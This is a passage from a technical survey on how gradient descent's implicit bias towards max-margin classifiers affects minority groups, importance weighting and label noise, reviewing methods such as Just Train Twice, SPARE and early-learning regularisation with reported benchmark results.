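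Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, report more mixed results against Adam. In small transformers trained on simple stories, Muon learned both rare and frequent tokens faster than Adam. But on two standard datasets with minority groups, Adam was slightly better on one and about equal on the other. They also compared Muon with momentum versions of normalised gradient descent and sign descent, on image datasets where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones. All three did about equally well on the common classes, but Muon did best on the rare ones, especially early in training.

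The early advantage agrees with Vasudeva and colleagues' theory, which uses the squared loss. In that theory, gradient descent and the simplified form of Muon converge to the same solution, so the gain on rare classes is temporary and matters most if training stops early. They also found that importance weights based on class frequency balance learning more strongly than Muon does. Unlike Muon, both these weights and logit adjustment, which shifts the scores inside the loss, require the class frequencies to be known.

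## Late training, when the smallest margins dominate

Minority examples and rare classes keep high weights after the common examples have lost most of theirs. If training continues and the model is flexible enough, it eventually classifies every training example correctly. All margins are then positive, and as they grow, each weight approaches exp(-m), where m is the example's margin. An example's share of the total weight becomes

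exp(-m) / [the sum of exp(-m) over all examples]

This is the softmax function applied to the negative margins. It depends only on the differences between margins, so an example whose margin is 3 higher than another's has about a twentieth of the other's weight. In a linear model, doubling all coefficients doubles these differences, so as the coefficients grow, the weight concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins.

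### Three examples

Take three examples with two input numbers each. Multiplying each input by its label gives the signed inputs (1, 1), (1, -1) and (3, 1). The first number is a core feature, since it always has the sign of the label, and the second is a spurious feature that has the wrong sign in the second example. A linear model without a constant term starts at zero and follows gradient flow on the logistic loss. Numerical integration gives these values, listed in the order of the examples:

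| Time t | Margins | Shares of the total weight | Length of the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1.70 |
| 3 | 1.20, 1.00, 3.40 | 43.3%, 50.6%, 6.0% | 1.12 |
| 30 | 3.01, 2.95, 8.97 | 48.5%, 51.4%, 0.1% | 1.00 |

The last column gives the length of the average of the signed inputs, each counted in proportion to its share of the total weight.

At t = 30, the third example has about 1/390 of the second example's weight, so removing the third example would hardly change the next update. The other two have nearly equal margins. If one's margin fell below the other's, its weight would rise relative to the other's and its margin would catch up. Examples that end up sharing the smallest margin are called support vectors because they alone determine the final boundary.

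### Why the direction approaches the max-margin classifier

A dataset is linearly separable if some linear model classifies every example correctly. On such data the logistic loss has no minimum, so gradient descent makes the coefficient vector grow without bound. The predicted labels depend only on the vector's direction, so the direction it converges to determines the final classifier.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the direction of the coefficient vector converges to that of the max-margin classifier. In outline, they first suppose that the direction has a limit. As the coefficients grow along it, the weights of all examples except the support vectors become negligible. Each update is then a sum of signed support vectors, each multiplied by a positive factor. These updates eventually outweigh all the earlier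 ones, so the coefficient vector also points along such a sum.

A separating classifier that is a positive combination of its own support vectors maximizes the smallest margin. In the example above, equal parts of (1, 1) and (1, -1) sum to a vector along (1, 0). Tilting the classifier away from this direction raises one support vector's margin and lowers the other's, so the smallest margin falls.

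The same reasoning gives the speed. If the smallest margin is about ln t after t steps, the largest weights are about 1/t, and so are the updates. Adding up updates of size 1/t over t steps gives a total of about ln t, which agrees with the starting assumption. The full theorem states that the coefficients are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest coefficient vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The limiting direction does not depend on the starting point or the step size, as long as the step is small enough for the standard convergence proof.

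Soudry and colleagues prove a similar result for many classes and the cross-entropy. For neural networks, their theorem applies only in special cases, such as when only one layer is trained and its ReLU units no longer switch on or off for any training example. The optimiser can also matter. On a small dataset, they found that weights trained with Adam still pointed in a different direction from the max-margin classifier after two million epochs. Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam is also biased towards the max-margin classifier, so the outcome may depend on the details of the algorithm or on how long it runs.

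### Weights as dual variables

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, reach the same limit by following the weights instead of the coefficients. Let q be the list of the examples' shares of the total weight, and let A be the average of the signed inputs y x weighted by q. Under the exponential loss, whose weights are exactly exp(-m), a gradient descent step moves the coefficients along A. It raises an example's margin in proportion to the inner product of its signed input with A. The example's share is therefore multiplied by

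exp(-h × [the inner product of y x and A])

where h is the step size times the current loss, and all shares are then rescaled to add up to one, as in AdaBoost. Examples that agree strongly with the current update lose weight, and examples that agree little or not at all gain it.

If h is at most 1 and no input is longer than 1, these changes never make A longer. In the limit, the shares make A as short as possible. By a classical duality result, this shortest length equals the largest margin that any coefficient vector of length one can achieve. In the three-example dataset, the length falls from 1.70 to 1, which matches the margin of 1 that the classifier (1, 0) gives its two support vectors.

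The coefficients are the primal variables of this problem, and the shares q are the dual variables, as the example weights were in *Gradient Starvation*. In the limit, the shares are the proportions in which the support vectors combine to form the classifier. Ji and Telgarsky extend the account to the logistic loss and other losses that approach zero. For some of these, such as losses with polynomial tails, the limit is no longer the max-margin classifier.

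### Why the approach is slow

With a fixed small step size, the loss after t steps falls as 1/t, but the error in the classifier's direction falls only as 1/ln t. Halving that error therefore takes the square of the number of steps, so a thousand steps become a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. The direction changes this slowly because the examples have small weights when the loss is low, so each step turns the classifier only slightly.

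Ji and Telgarsky show that for the exponential loss the error is of order ln n / ln t, where n is the number of examples, and that this rate cannot be improved in general. Their worst case has one example with the signed input (0.1, 0) and n - 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2). The max-margin classifier uses only the first coordinate, but the many copies push up the coefficient on the second coordinate early in training. Nothing later reduces it, because the single hard example has a zero there. This coefficient ends up at least ln n - ln 2, which is about 6.2 for a thousand examples, and it becomes less important only because the first coefficient keeps growing. The same happens to the spurious coefficient in the four-point dataset.

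Slow growth of the margin can still be useful. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the coefficients grow, the margins of misclassified images become more negative, so the loss on these images rises even if there are fewer of them. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

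### Larger steps

The direction converges slowly because the gradients shrink while the step size stays fixed. Under the exponential loss, the gradient is the loss multiplied by A, so a step size of one divided by the current loss moves the coefficients by exactly A each time, and the updates no longer shrink. Ji and Telgarsky prove that the error in the direction then falls as (ln n)/t. They note that such step sizes, which grow exponentially during training, are rarely used in practice, and that it is unclear whether the method would work for deep networks.

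More recent papers show that large steps can make the loss fall much faster. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (Kale, Marion and colleagues, 2026) gives a schedule of growing steps that depends only on the starting point and a known margin of the data. With this schedule, the loss falls nearly exponentially and never rises. In earlier methods of this kind, the loss oscillated for a time.

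Musat and Boumal (2026) prove in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* that gradient descent with a very large constant step size can reach any target loss within about 4n/γ² steps, given n examples with inputs of length at most 1 and a margin γ. With 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.1, that is about 400,000 steps, whether the target loss is a thousandth or a billionth, though the lower target requires a larger step size.

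Their proof divides the coefficients by a huge step size, which doesn't change the predicted classes but turns the example weight into a step function of the rescaled margin. Misclassified examples have weight one, correctly classified examples have weight zero, and ties have weight one half. In this limit, gradient descent becomes a version of the perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that adds up the misclassified examples and stops when there are none.

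These two 2026 results are about the loss, and a low loss does not imply that the classifier is near the max-margin direction. Multiplying the coefficients of any separating classifier by a large enough number makes the loss as small as one likes without moving the boundary. This is true even of the perceptron's boundary, which is the first it finds that separates the data and may pass very close to some examples. Musat and Boumal cite an earlier proof that the direction still converges to the max-margin classifier for any constant step size. Large steps keep the loss from falling slowly, but only Ji and Telgarsky's result directly shows faster convergence to the max-margin direction.

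### Importance weights fade

Late in training, an example with importance weight c and margin m has weight c exp(-m), which equals exp(-(m - ln c)). The importance weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln c from the margin, which is only about 5.5 for c = 256. This makes a great difference at the start, when all margins are near zero, but matters less as the margins grow without limit, because the subtracted amount stays the same.

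In the three-example dataset, an importance weight of 19 on the second example would eventually hold the spurious coefficient near -1.47 instead of zero. The core coefficient would keep growing as ln t, so the direction would still approach (1, 0). The max-margin classifier depends on where the examples lie, not on their importance weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary neural networks behave in the same way. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 5,000 of each. They weighted the two classes in the loss at seventeen different ratios, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained nine networks at each ratio from different random starts. Early in training, networks with a higher weight on dogs labelled more test images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear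 relation to the share of images labelled as dogs.

The differently weighted networks also largely agreed on individual images. After a majority vote over each version's nine runs, an average of 82 per cent of the 17 versions gave a test image the same label. Single runs with the same weights but different random starts agreed 78 per cent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the vote removes some random variation, but they suggest that the weights had little lasting effect.

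Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain the fading formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, using the implicit bias of gradient descent and margin theory.

The effect of the weights can take much longer to fade than a normal training run lasts. Byrd and Lipton also adapted BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Practitioners usually train for three or four epochs on such a task, but with the more extreme weights, the proportion of pairs that the model classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilise. A weighted loss may therefore work as intended in a short run but stop working in a long one.

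Weight decay, which Byrd and Lipton call L2 regularisation, preserved part of the effect because it keeps the coefficients, and so the margins, from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not preserve it. A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still showed an effect after 1,000 epochs. The effect vanished when the normalisation was removed, and Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain this difference.

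Removing examples, unlike reweighting them, had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network labelled more test images as the other class, and importance weights in the loss did not correct this. Discarding examples changes which points the classifier has to separate, so it can move the max-margin boundary.

### Geometric skew

Late in training, the minority group gets a large share of the weight. In the four-point dataset, this gradually reduces the relative reliance on the spurious feature, because the max-margin classifier does not use that feature. On other data, the max-margin classifier does use it, and longer training does not remove the reliance.

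Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to the geometric skew in the data. Suppose a classifier may use only the core features and must give every example a margin of at least 1. Let N_all be the length of the shortest coefficient vector that achieves this, and N_min the length of the shortest one that achieves it for the minority group alone. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they found that the required length grows with the number of examples, so N_min is much smaller than N_all because the minority group is small. They do not prove why the length grows, but suspect that larger samples contain more unusual examples that are hard to separate.

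The max-margin classifier is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so it takes the cheapest route. A moderate coefficient on the spurious feature takes care of most of the majority group, and a short vector of core coefficients is enough to correct the minority. For a spurious feature of size 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its coefficient w_sp satisfies

1 - 2√(N_min/N_all) ≤ w_sp ≤ N_all/N_min - 1

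If N_min is a hundredth of N_all, the coefficient is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example whose margin was close to 1. In the four-point dataset, the minority is as hard to separate as the whole dataset, so N_min equals N_all and the upper bound is zero.

Nagarajan and colleagues also link the skew to failures of neural networks. In one test, they coloured most pictures of cats and dogs bluish and a minority greenish, regardless of label. A residual network lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all test pictures were greenish. They attribute this to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. The theorem does not cover such networks, so it only suggests an explanation.

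### Fitting the minority group through noise

Puli and colleagues prove a stronger failure for the kind of data in their linear experiment, with a perfect core feature, a large spurious feature and many coordinates of noise. Their theorem states that the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature, with high probability, under these conditions:

- The minority group has k examples, fewer than a tenth of all n.
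- The number of input dimensions d is at least a constant times k ln(3n).
- The size B of the spurious feature exceeds a constant times √(d/k).

On a new minority example, the core and spurious features together then push towards the wrong label, and the noise is as likely to help as to hurt, so accuracy on these examples is at most 50 per cent. The theorem also covers models with fewer coefficients than training examples.

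A rough calculation shows why noise is so attractive to the max-margin classifier. Suppose the spurious feature contributes u to the score and the core feature 1 - u, so that majority examples have a margin of 1. Minority examples then have a margin of 1 - 2u and need another 2u from the noise. If the noise vectors of different examples are exactly at right angles and have squared length d, this adds 4u²k/d to the squared length of the coefficient vector. The total is

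(1 - u)² + u²/B² + 4u²k/d

The norm of the weights is smallest at u = 1/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/d). The spurious feature therefore contributes more than the core feature if 1/B² + 4k/d is below 1. When B is large, this requires a little more than four noise coordinates for each minority example. Memorising an example adds less to the norm when there are more noise coordinates, and the total added is small when the minority is small.

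Puli and colleagues' experiment had about 100 minority examples among 1,000, and 298 noise coordinates. That is about three noise coordinates per minority example, which is close to the border in this calculation. It is unclear whether the theorem covers this case, because k ln(3n) is about 800 and the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. Still, accuracy on new minority examples was about 30 per cent, clearly worse than guessing. This may be partly because the noise vectors are not quite at right angles, and partly because the early reliance on the spurious feature would fade only slowly even if the max-margin classifier did not rely on that feature.

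### Larger models

Adding parameters usually makes it easier to memorise individual examples. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested how this affects minority groups, using importance weights that gave each group the same total weight. They trained residual networks of different widths on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random features of its output.

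| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models with zero training error | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell with model size on both datasets. The small models could not fit every example, so the importance weights forced them to learn features that worked for all groups. The large models could fit every example, and the weights then had little influence on how they fit them.

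Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by the number of examples each solution has to memorise. In their theoretical model, the core feature is noisy and the spurious feature is almost noiseless. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise the examples in which noise hides that feature, which are a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. Each memorised example makes the coefficient vector longer, so the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature if the minority is small enough.

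They prove that if there are enough noise coordinates and the minority makes up at most one example in 2,001, the worst-group error is at least two thirds. Without noise coordinates, a classifier trained with importance weights has a worst-group error below one quarter in a comparable case. The proof requires a far smaller minority than the one in Waterbirds, but simulations with a 10 per cent minority showed the same pattern. Worst-group error was 28.5 per cent for the best small model and levelled off at about 55 per cent for very large models. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group too.

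This suggests discarding majority examples instead of giving them less weight. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 per cent of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best small network trained on all the data with importance weights. Their average errors were about the same, at 11.1 and 11.3 per cent respectively. With the majority gone, the model can no longer avoid memorising many examples by using the spurious feature.

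Stopping or restraining training before the margins grow large can also help. The best of Puli and colleagues' ordinary training runs on CelebA used a large learning rate and strong weight decay, and stopped at epoch 13. The loss was then about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority group, so the two groups had similar margins. The worst-group test accuracy was 72.8 per cent, about 20 percentage points higher than in a run with a smaller learning rate. Sagawa and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large models, though it raised their average error.

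### The same task with and without noise

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate the role of memorisation by training a model on two versions of a task. In both, the spurious feature agrees with the label for 90 per cent of the training examples and is scaled up by a factor of five, so the model learns it first. The inputs in one version contain only the core and spurious features, while each input in the other also contains its own random numbers.

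Without the random numbers, the model first classified the majority through the spurious feature, then turned its boundary towards the core feature to fit the minority, and ended up classifying new examples of both groups correctly. With the random numbers, it also reached a training loss of almost zero, but it failed on new minority examples. Bayat and colleagues prove matching results for linear models with very weak weight decay and very large datasets. Without individual noise, the test accuracy approaches 100 per cent. With enough noise and a large enough spurious feature, the model predicts the label associated with the spurious feature, so its accuracy on new minority examples approaches zero.

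In both versions, minority examples keep high weights while the model gets them wrong, and the model eventually fits them. A high weight ensures that an example gets fitted, but it does not determine which feature the model uses to fit it. The weight multiplies the example's whole gradient, so it scales the core-feature and noise components by the same factor. What the model learns from the example depends on the sizes of these components and on whether other examples reinforce them.

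The margin of a training example is therefore a poor test of whether the model has learned anything general from it. Bayat and colleagues use predictions on held-out data instead. They train two auxiliary networks on separate halves of the training set, and each predicts label probabilities for the half it has not seen. After calibrating these probabilities, they add the logarithms to the main model's logits inside the loss. With two classes, a held-out probability of 0.1 for the correct label lowers an example's margin inside the loss by ln 9, or 2.2, and a probability of 0.9 raises it by the same amount. Examples that the auxiliary networks get wrong therefore keep a high weight for longer.

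In a comparison that used group labels only to choose the best model, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 88.1 per cent on Waterbirds and from 47.2 to 90.5 per cent on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 90.4 per cent on Waterbirds and from 95.6 to 92.4 per cent on CelebA. The shift for each example is fixed, so it acts like an importance weight once the margins are large, and its effect should likewise fade in a long run. Bayat and colleagues stop training when worst-group accuracy on validation data stops improving, and the method may need this early stopping to succeed.

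Held-out predictions cannot distinguish a rare but correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one. The auxiliary networks are likely to get both wrong, and the main model then gives both a high weight until it has fitted or memorised them.

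## Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

The example weight depends only on the margin. If a model gives an example's recorded label a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.9. A bird classifier might give the recorded label that probability for a picture of a waterbird in a forest, which it misclassifies as a landbird because of the trees, for an ordinary landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, or for a blurred picture of an ordinary bird in its usual surroundings. A practitioner would want the model to learn from the first picture, ignore the second and perhaps learn a little from the third, but the logistic loss gives all three the same weight.

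Many methods for noisy labels discard or correct examples with a high loss early in training, while many methods for minority groups give those examples more weight. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses a tool for detecting wrong labels to find minority examples, on the grounds that both kinds contradict the dominant features the model has learned. The tool measures how much an example's loss rises when the model is trained without it.

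### True labels first, wrong labels later

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear classifier trained on data some of whose labels are wrong. The data form two clouds of points in p dimensions, one for each class, centred at v and -v, where v is a unit vector. The points scatter around the centres with standard deviation σ in each dimension. Liu and colleagues replace a fraction Δ of the labels with random ones. Half of the replacements are right, so a fraction Δ/2 of the labels are wrong.

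A correctly labelled point pushes the coefficients towards v, and a mislabelled one pushes them away. Near the start of training, all weights are about one half, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, the net push is still towards v, but it is only 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 times as strong as with clean labels. The model then starts to predict the true class even for mislabelled points.

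A rough calculation shows how this progress ends. Let q be the fraction of wrong labels, and suppose that correctly labelled examples have reached a margin of m and mislabelled ones a margin of -m. The push along v is then proportional to

(1-q) sigmoid(-m) - q sigmoid(m)

This is zero at m = ln((1-q)/q), the same balance as in the XOR model, with the mislabelled examples in place of the minority group. For q = 0.2, the margin is 1.39, and the weights are 0.2 for a clean example and 0.8 for a mislabelled one. The pushes along v now cancel, but those along each example's own random components do not, so the model goes on to fit the mislabelled examples using those components.

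Liu and colleagues prove the beginning and the end of this course. The theorem requires σ to be below a constant that depends only on Δ, and the ratio of dimensions to examples to lie between 1 - Δ/2 and 1. With 20 per cent wrong labels, 1,000 examples would need between 800 and 1,000 dimensions. With high probability for large datasets, three things then hold:

- For a number of steps at least proportional to one over the learning rate, the updates stay well aligned with v. By the end of this phase, the model predicts the true class for over 99.99 per cent of the mislabelled examples, up from about half.
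- Over the same phase, the weights of clean examples shrink on average and those of mislabelled examples grow.
- In the long run, the model fits every wrong label.

The early phase in the proof ends while typical weights are still within about 0.05 of one half, long before the balance point. The proof of memorisation is separate. With that many dimensions, some linear classifier fits all the recorded labels, and gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually reaches one. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes.

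A deep network behaves similarly. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40 per cent of the labels at random. The network first learned to predict the true class, even for many of the mislabelled images, and later switched to predicting the wrong labels.

### Early-learning regularisation

To prevent the switch, Liu and colleagues add a term to the cross-entropy that holds the model to its early predictions. For each example they keep a target t, a running average of the probabilities the model has given to each class so far. The added term is

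(λ/n) × [the sum of log(1 - p·t) over all examples]

where p is the list of current probabilities, p·t is its inner product with the target, and λ sets the strength. The term falls steeply as p·t approaches one, so minimising it favours confident agreement with the target. In the gradient, the residual p - y becomes p - y + λg, where g depends on p and t but not on the recorded label.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and both the current prediction and the target give A a probability of 0.9. The entry of g for class A is then -0.4. With λ = 2, this raises the weight of an example labelled A from 0.1 to 0.9 and cuts the weight of an example labelled B from 0.9 to 0.1. The clean examples therefore keep contributing to the gradient, while the mislabelled ones contribute very little.

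On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent label noise, this raised test accuracy from 81.9 to 89.2 per cent. With 80 per cent noise, accuracy rose from 53.8 to 73.9 per cent. On a million clothing pictures from shopping websites, where an estimated 38.5 per cent of the labels are wrong, the gain was smaller, from 69.1 to 72.9 per cent.

The calculation is the same whether the label or the early prediction is wrong. If A is "landbird" and the example is a correctly labelled waterbird in a forest, its weight also falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The method relies on early predictions being mostly right where they contradict the label. That is plausible for random labelling errors, but for minority groups the early predictions are systematically wrong.

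### Using early mistakes to find the minority

Methods for minority groups make the opposite assumption, that a label which contradicts the early predictions is probably right. *Learning from Failure*, which Nam and colleagues published in 2020, trains two networks side by side. The first uses generalised cross-entropy, a loss that emphasises examples the network already classifies well, so it comes to rely more and more on the spurious feature. The second uses ordinary cross-entropy, with an importance weight on each example equal to

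(loss in the first network) / (loss in the first network + loss in the second)

A waterbird in a forest with a loss of 2 in the first network and 0.5 in the second gets an importance weight of 0.8. An ordinary landbird with losses of 0.05 and 0.2 gets 0.2. A mislabelled picture has a high loss in both networks at first, so its weight is near one half. The ratio therefore gives some protection against wrong labels, but this protection fades as the second network memorises the picture, because its loss there falls and its weight rises.

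*Just Train Twice*, which Evan Liu and colleagues published in 2021, trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that this model misclassifies. It then adds many copies of these examples to the training set and trains a second model on the enlarged set. With two classes, the collected examples are those with a negative margin, and therefore an example weight above one half.

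*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) groups examples by the model's outputs instead of its errors. Its theory covers a wide two-layer network trained with the squared loss, which behaves almost like a linear model early in training. During this period, the part of the output due to a spurious feature grows in proportion to the feature's squared length times the difference between the numbers of examples with that feature in the two classes. For the land background in Waterbirds, this difference is 3,498 − 56 = 3,442. If the majority group in each class is much larger than the minority group and the noise is not too strong, the model's outputs for the two groups are clearly different.

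Their method, SPARE, has three steps:

1. Train a network for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, sort the examples into clusters by the network's output. A standard measure of how well the clusters separate determines their number.
3. Continue training on batches that draw more often from small clusters and less often from large ones.

The four-point model shows how clustering can identify a group that has no misclassified examples. With features of equal size, the majority margin at t = 1 is 0.76 and the minority margin is 0.05. Both are positive, so *Just Train Twice* would find no misclassified examples to copy, but the two sets of outputs are easy to tell apart.

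Yang and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on three image datasets. The third, UrbanCars, has two spurious features: the background and an object near the car.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| *Learning from Failure* | 78.0 | 77.2 | 34.0 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 83.1 | 81.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 91.6 | 90.3 | 76.9 |

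Better identification of the minority accounts for only part of SPARE's advantage. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's clusters with the copying step of *Just Train Twice*, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2 per cent. With SPARE's own sampling, which emphasises small clusters less when the clusters are less distinct, it was 91.6 per cent.

### When to stop the first model

If the first model in *Just Train Twice* stops training too early, its errors mostly reflect its random starting point. If it stops too late, it has fitted the minority examples and makes few errors on them. Practitioners usually choose the stopping time using a validation set with a group label for every example, even though these methods are meant to work without group labels. According to Yang and colleagues, competing methods search over stopping times from epoch 1 to epoch 60. Comparing these times by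 final accuracy also requires training a second model for each one.

In *Just Train Twice*, training the first model for one more epoch can change which shortcut the second model avoids. On UrbanCars, when the first model was trained for one epoch, the second model's accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points on cars with an unusual background and by 13.3 on cars with an unusual object nearby. When the first model was trained for two epochs, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points. When both the background and the object were unusual, accuracy fell by at least 40 points in either case, compared with 8.9 for SPARE.

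LaBonte and Muthukumar's lower bound on the stopping time (the end of their Phase I) is roughly step 35 in their example with 100 input dimensions. The bound hardly depends on the number of dimensions d, because its main term grows only as ln(ln d). Going from 100 dimensions to 150,000 increases that term by only about 60 per cent. This is consistent with SPARE's success after one or two epochs, though LaBonte and Muthukumar's network sees new examples at every step, so their step counts do not translate directly into epochs.

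The theorem sets no upper limit on the stopping time. In the simulations where the network learned XOR, the useful period would run from about step 35 to some time after step 500, as errors gradually become less reliable for identifying minority examples. The period may be less distinct in other cases, since *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks do not always learn spurious and core features in separate phases.

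SPARE narrows the search to the first epochs, but on the standard datasets Yang and colleagues still used group labels in the validation set to choose among them. They also trained a network from scratch on a nine-class subset of ImageNet with no known groups, and inspected the clusters by eye at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8 they found a cluster of insects on green leaves. The network had learned to associate green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects.

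Another way round the problem is to measure losses on held-out examples, which the model cannot have memorised. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) compute a fully trained model's losses on such examples. They select equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples in each class and retrain only the last layer on these. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the proportion of minority examples rises as the selection narrows to the highest losses. The proportion of mislabelled examples would probably rise too.

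### Difficulty scores and the background

Some researchers use early losses to choose a smaller training set. The best-known score for this is EL2N, which Paul and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. It is the average length of an example's residual early in training. With two classes, the residual's length is the example's weight times the square root of two, so EL2N ranks examples exactly by their average weight early in training. Other scores use the average loss or margin over many epochs.

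Such scores are meant to measure how hard an example is. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that in data with a strong shortcut, the scores mainly measure whether the shortcut works for that example. An odd-looking landbird in a forest gets a low score, and a typical one on a lake gets a high score. When they removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds and retrained, the EL2N scores of their example pictures changed considerably.

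Their theorem applies to very wide networks whose parameters hardly move during training. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α the fraction of examples in the majority group. If

β_s(2α - 1) > β_c

there is a period at the start of training in which the expected loss is below log 2 for every majority example and above log 2 for every minority example. The expectation is over random starting values. Since log 2 is the logistic loss at a margin of zero, the majority examples have positive expected margins and the minority examples negative ones. The condition has the same form as B²(2p-1) > 1, the condition for the minority margin to fall at first in the four-point model.

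The theorem proves that such a period exists but gives no useful estimate of its length. Fazla and Hashemi also argue that the spurious feature affects scores throughout training. The theorem does not prove this, but it is plausible for scores that average over all epochs, because the early losses stay in the average.

They propose separate scores for the two kinds of feature. A first network learns the spurious feature through training that gives the lowest-loss examples more weight after every epoch. A second network then trains with the logarithms of the first one's probabilities added to its output scores, much as in Bayat and colleagues' method, so that it has to learn what the first one missed. An example's spurious score is its average loss in the first network, and its core score is its average loss in the second. For the 100 Waterbirds pictures with the highest core scores, these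 scores closely matched those of a network trained on the birds alone (cosine similarity 0.918). The core score can pick out a hard but ordinary picture that EL2N would rank as easy.

To build a small training set, Fazla and Hashemi first take examples with high spurious scores, then fill the remaining places with examples across the range of core scores. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, of ordinary networks trained on a tenth of the data, chosen in different ways. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are two other image datasets with spurious features.

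| Selected tenth | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest EL2N | 39.9 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| Random | 62.2 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Highest EL2N | 88.1 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Two-score method | 91.9 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| Equal groups, using group labels | 92.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |

On Waterbirds, the same kind of network trained on all the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.2 per cent. Discarding nine tenths of the pictures raised this by almost 11 points but lowered average accuracy from 98.0 to 92.8 per cent.

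Choosing the examples with the highest EL2N scores also worked well on Waterbirds. A tenth of the data is about 480 pictures, twice the size of the minority group, so a score that mostly reflects the background can pick out nearly the whole group. On the other two datasets, this did worse than choosing at random. A high score therefore doesn't reliably identify useful examples, even when nobody has added wrong labels.

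### Both problems in the same data

When a dataset contains both wrong labels and a minority group, the high-loss examples are a mixture of mislabelled and minority examples. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) defines this as a separate problem, in which training has to emphasise minority examples while reducing the influence of wrong labels.

Suppose someone flips 10 per cent of the labels in Waterbirds at random, and the first model of *Just Train Twice* predicts from the background alone. It misclassifies the 216 minority pictures whose labels are still right and about 456 majority pictures whose labels are now wrong, so two thirds of its errors are due to wrong labels. The other 24 minority pictures are not among its errors, because their flipped labels match the background.

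In clean data, 19 copies of each minority picture would balance the groups. Making 19 copies of each error here produces a training set in which the core feature, the type of bird, agrees with the recorded label only 49 per cent of the time, so it is no longer a better guide than a coin toss. If 5 per cent of the labels were flipped, half of the errors would be mislabelled pictures, and the type of bird would agree with the label in 67 per cent of the new set.

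*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with four other methods. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the first model handles badly. Group DRO uses known group labels to give more weight to groups with a high loss. KNN-RAD corrects labels that differ from those of similar examples, then retrains the last layer. POTER, the paper's own method, does not use losses to choose its weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds for different proportions of randomly flipped training labels.

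| Method | None flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
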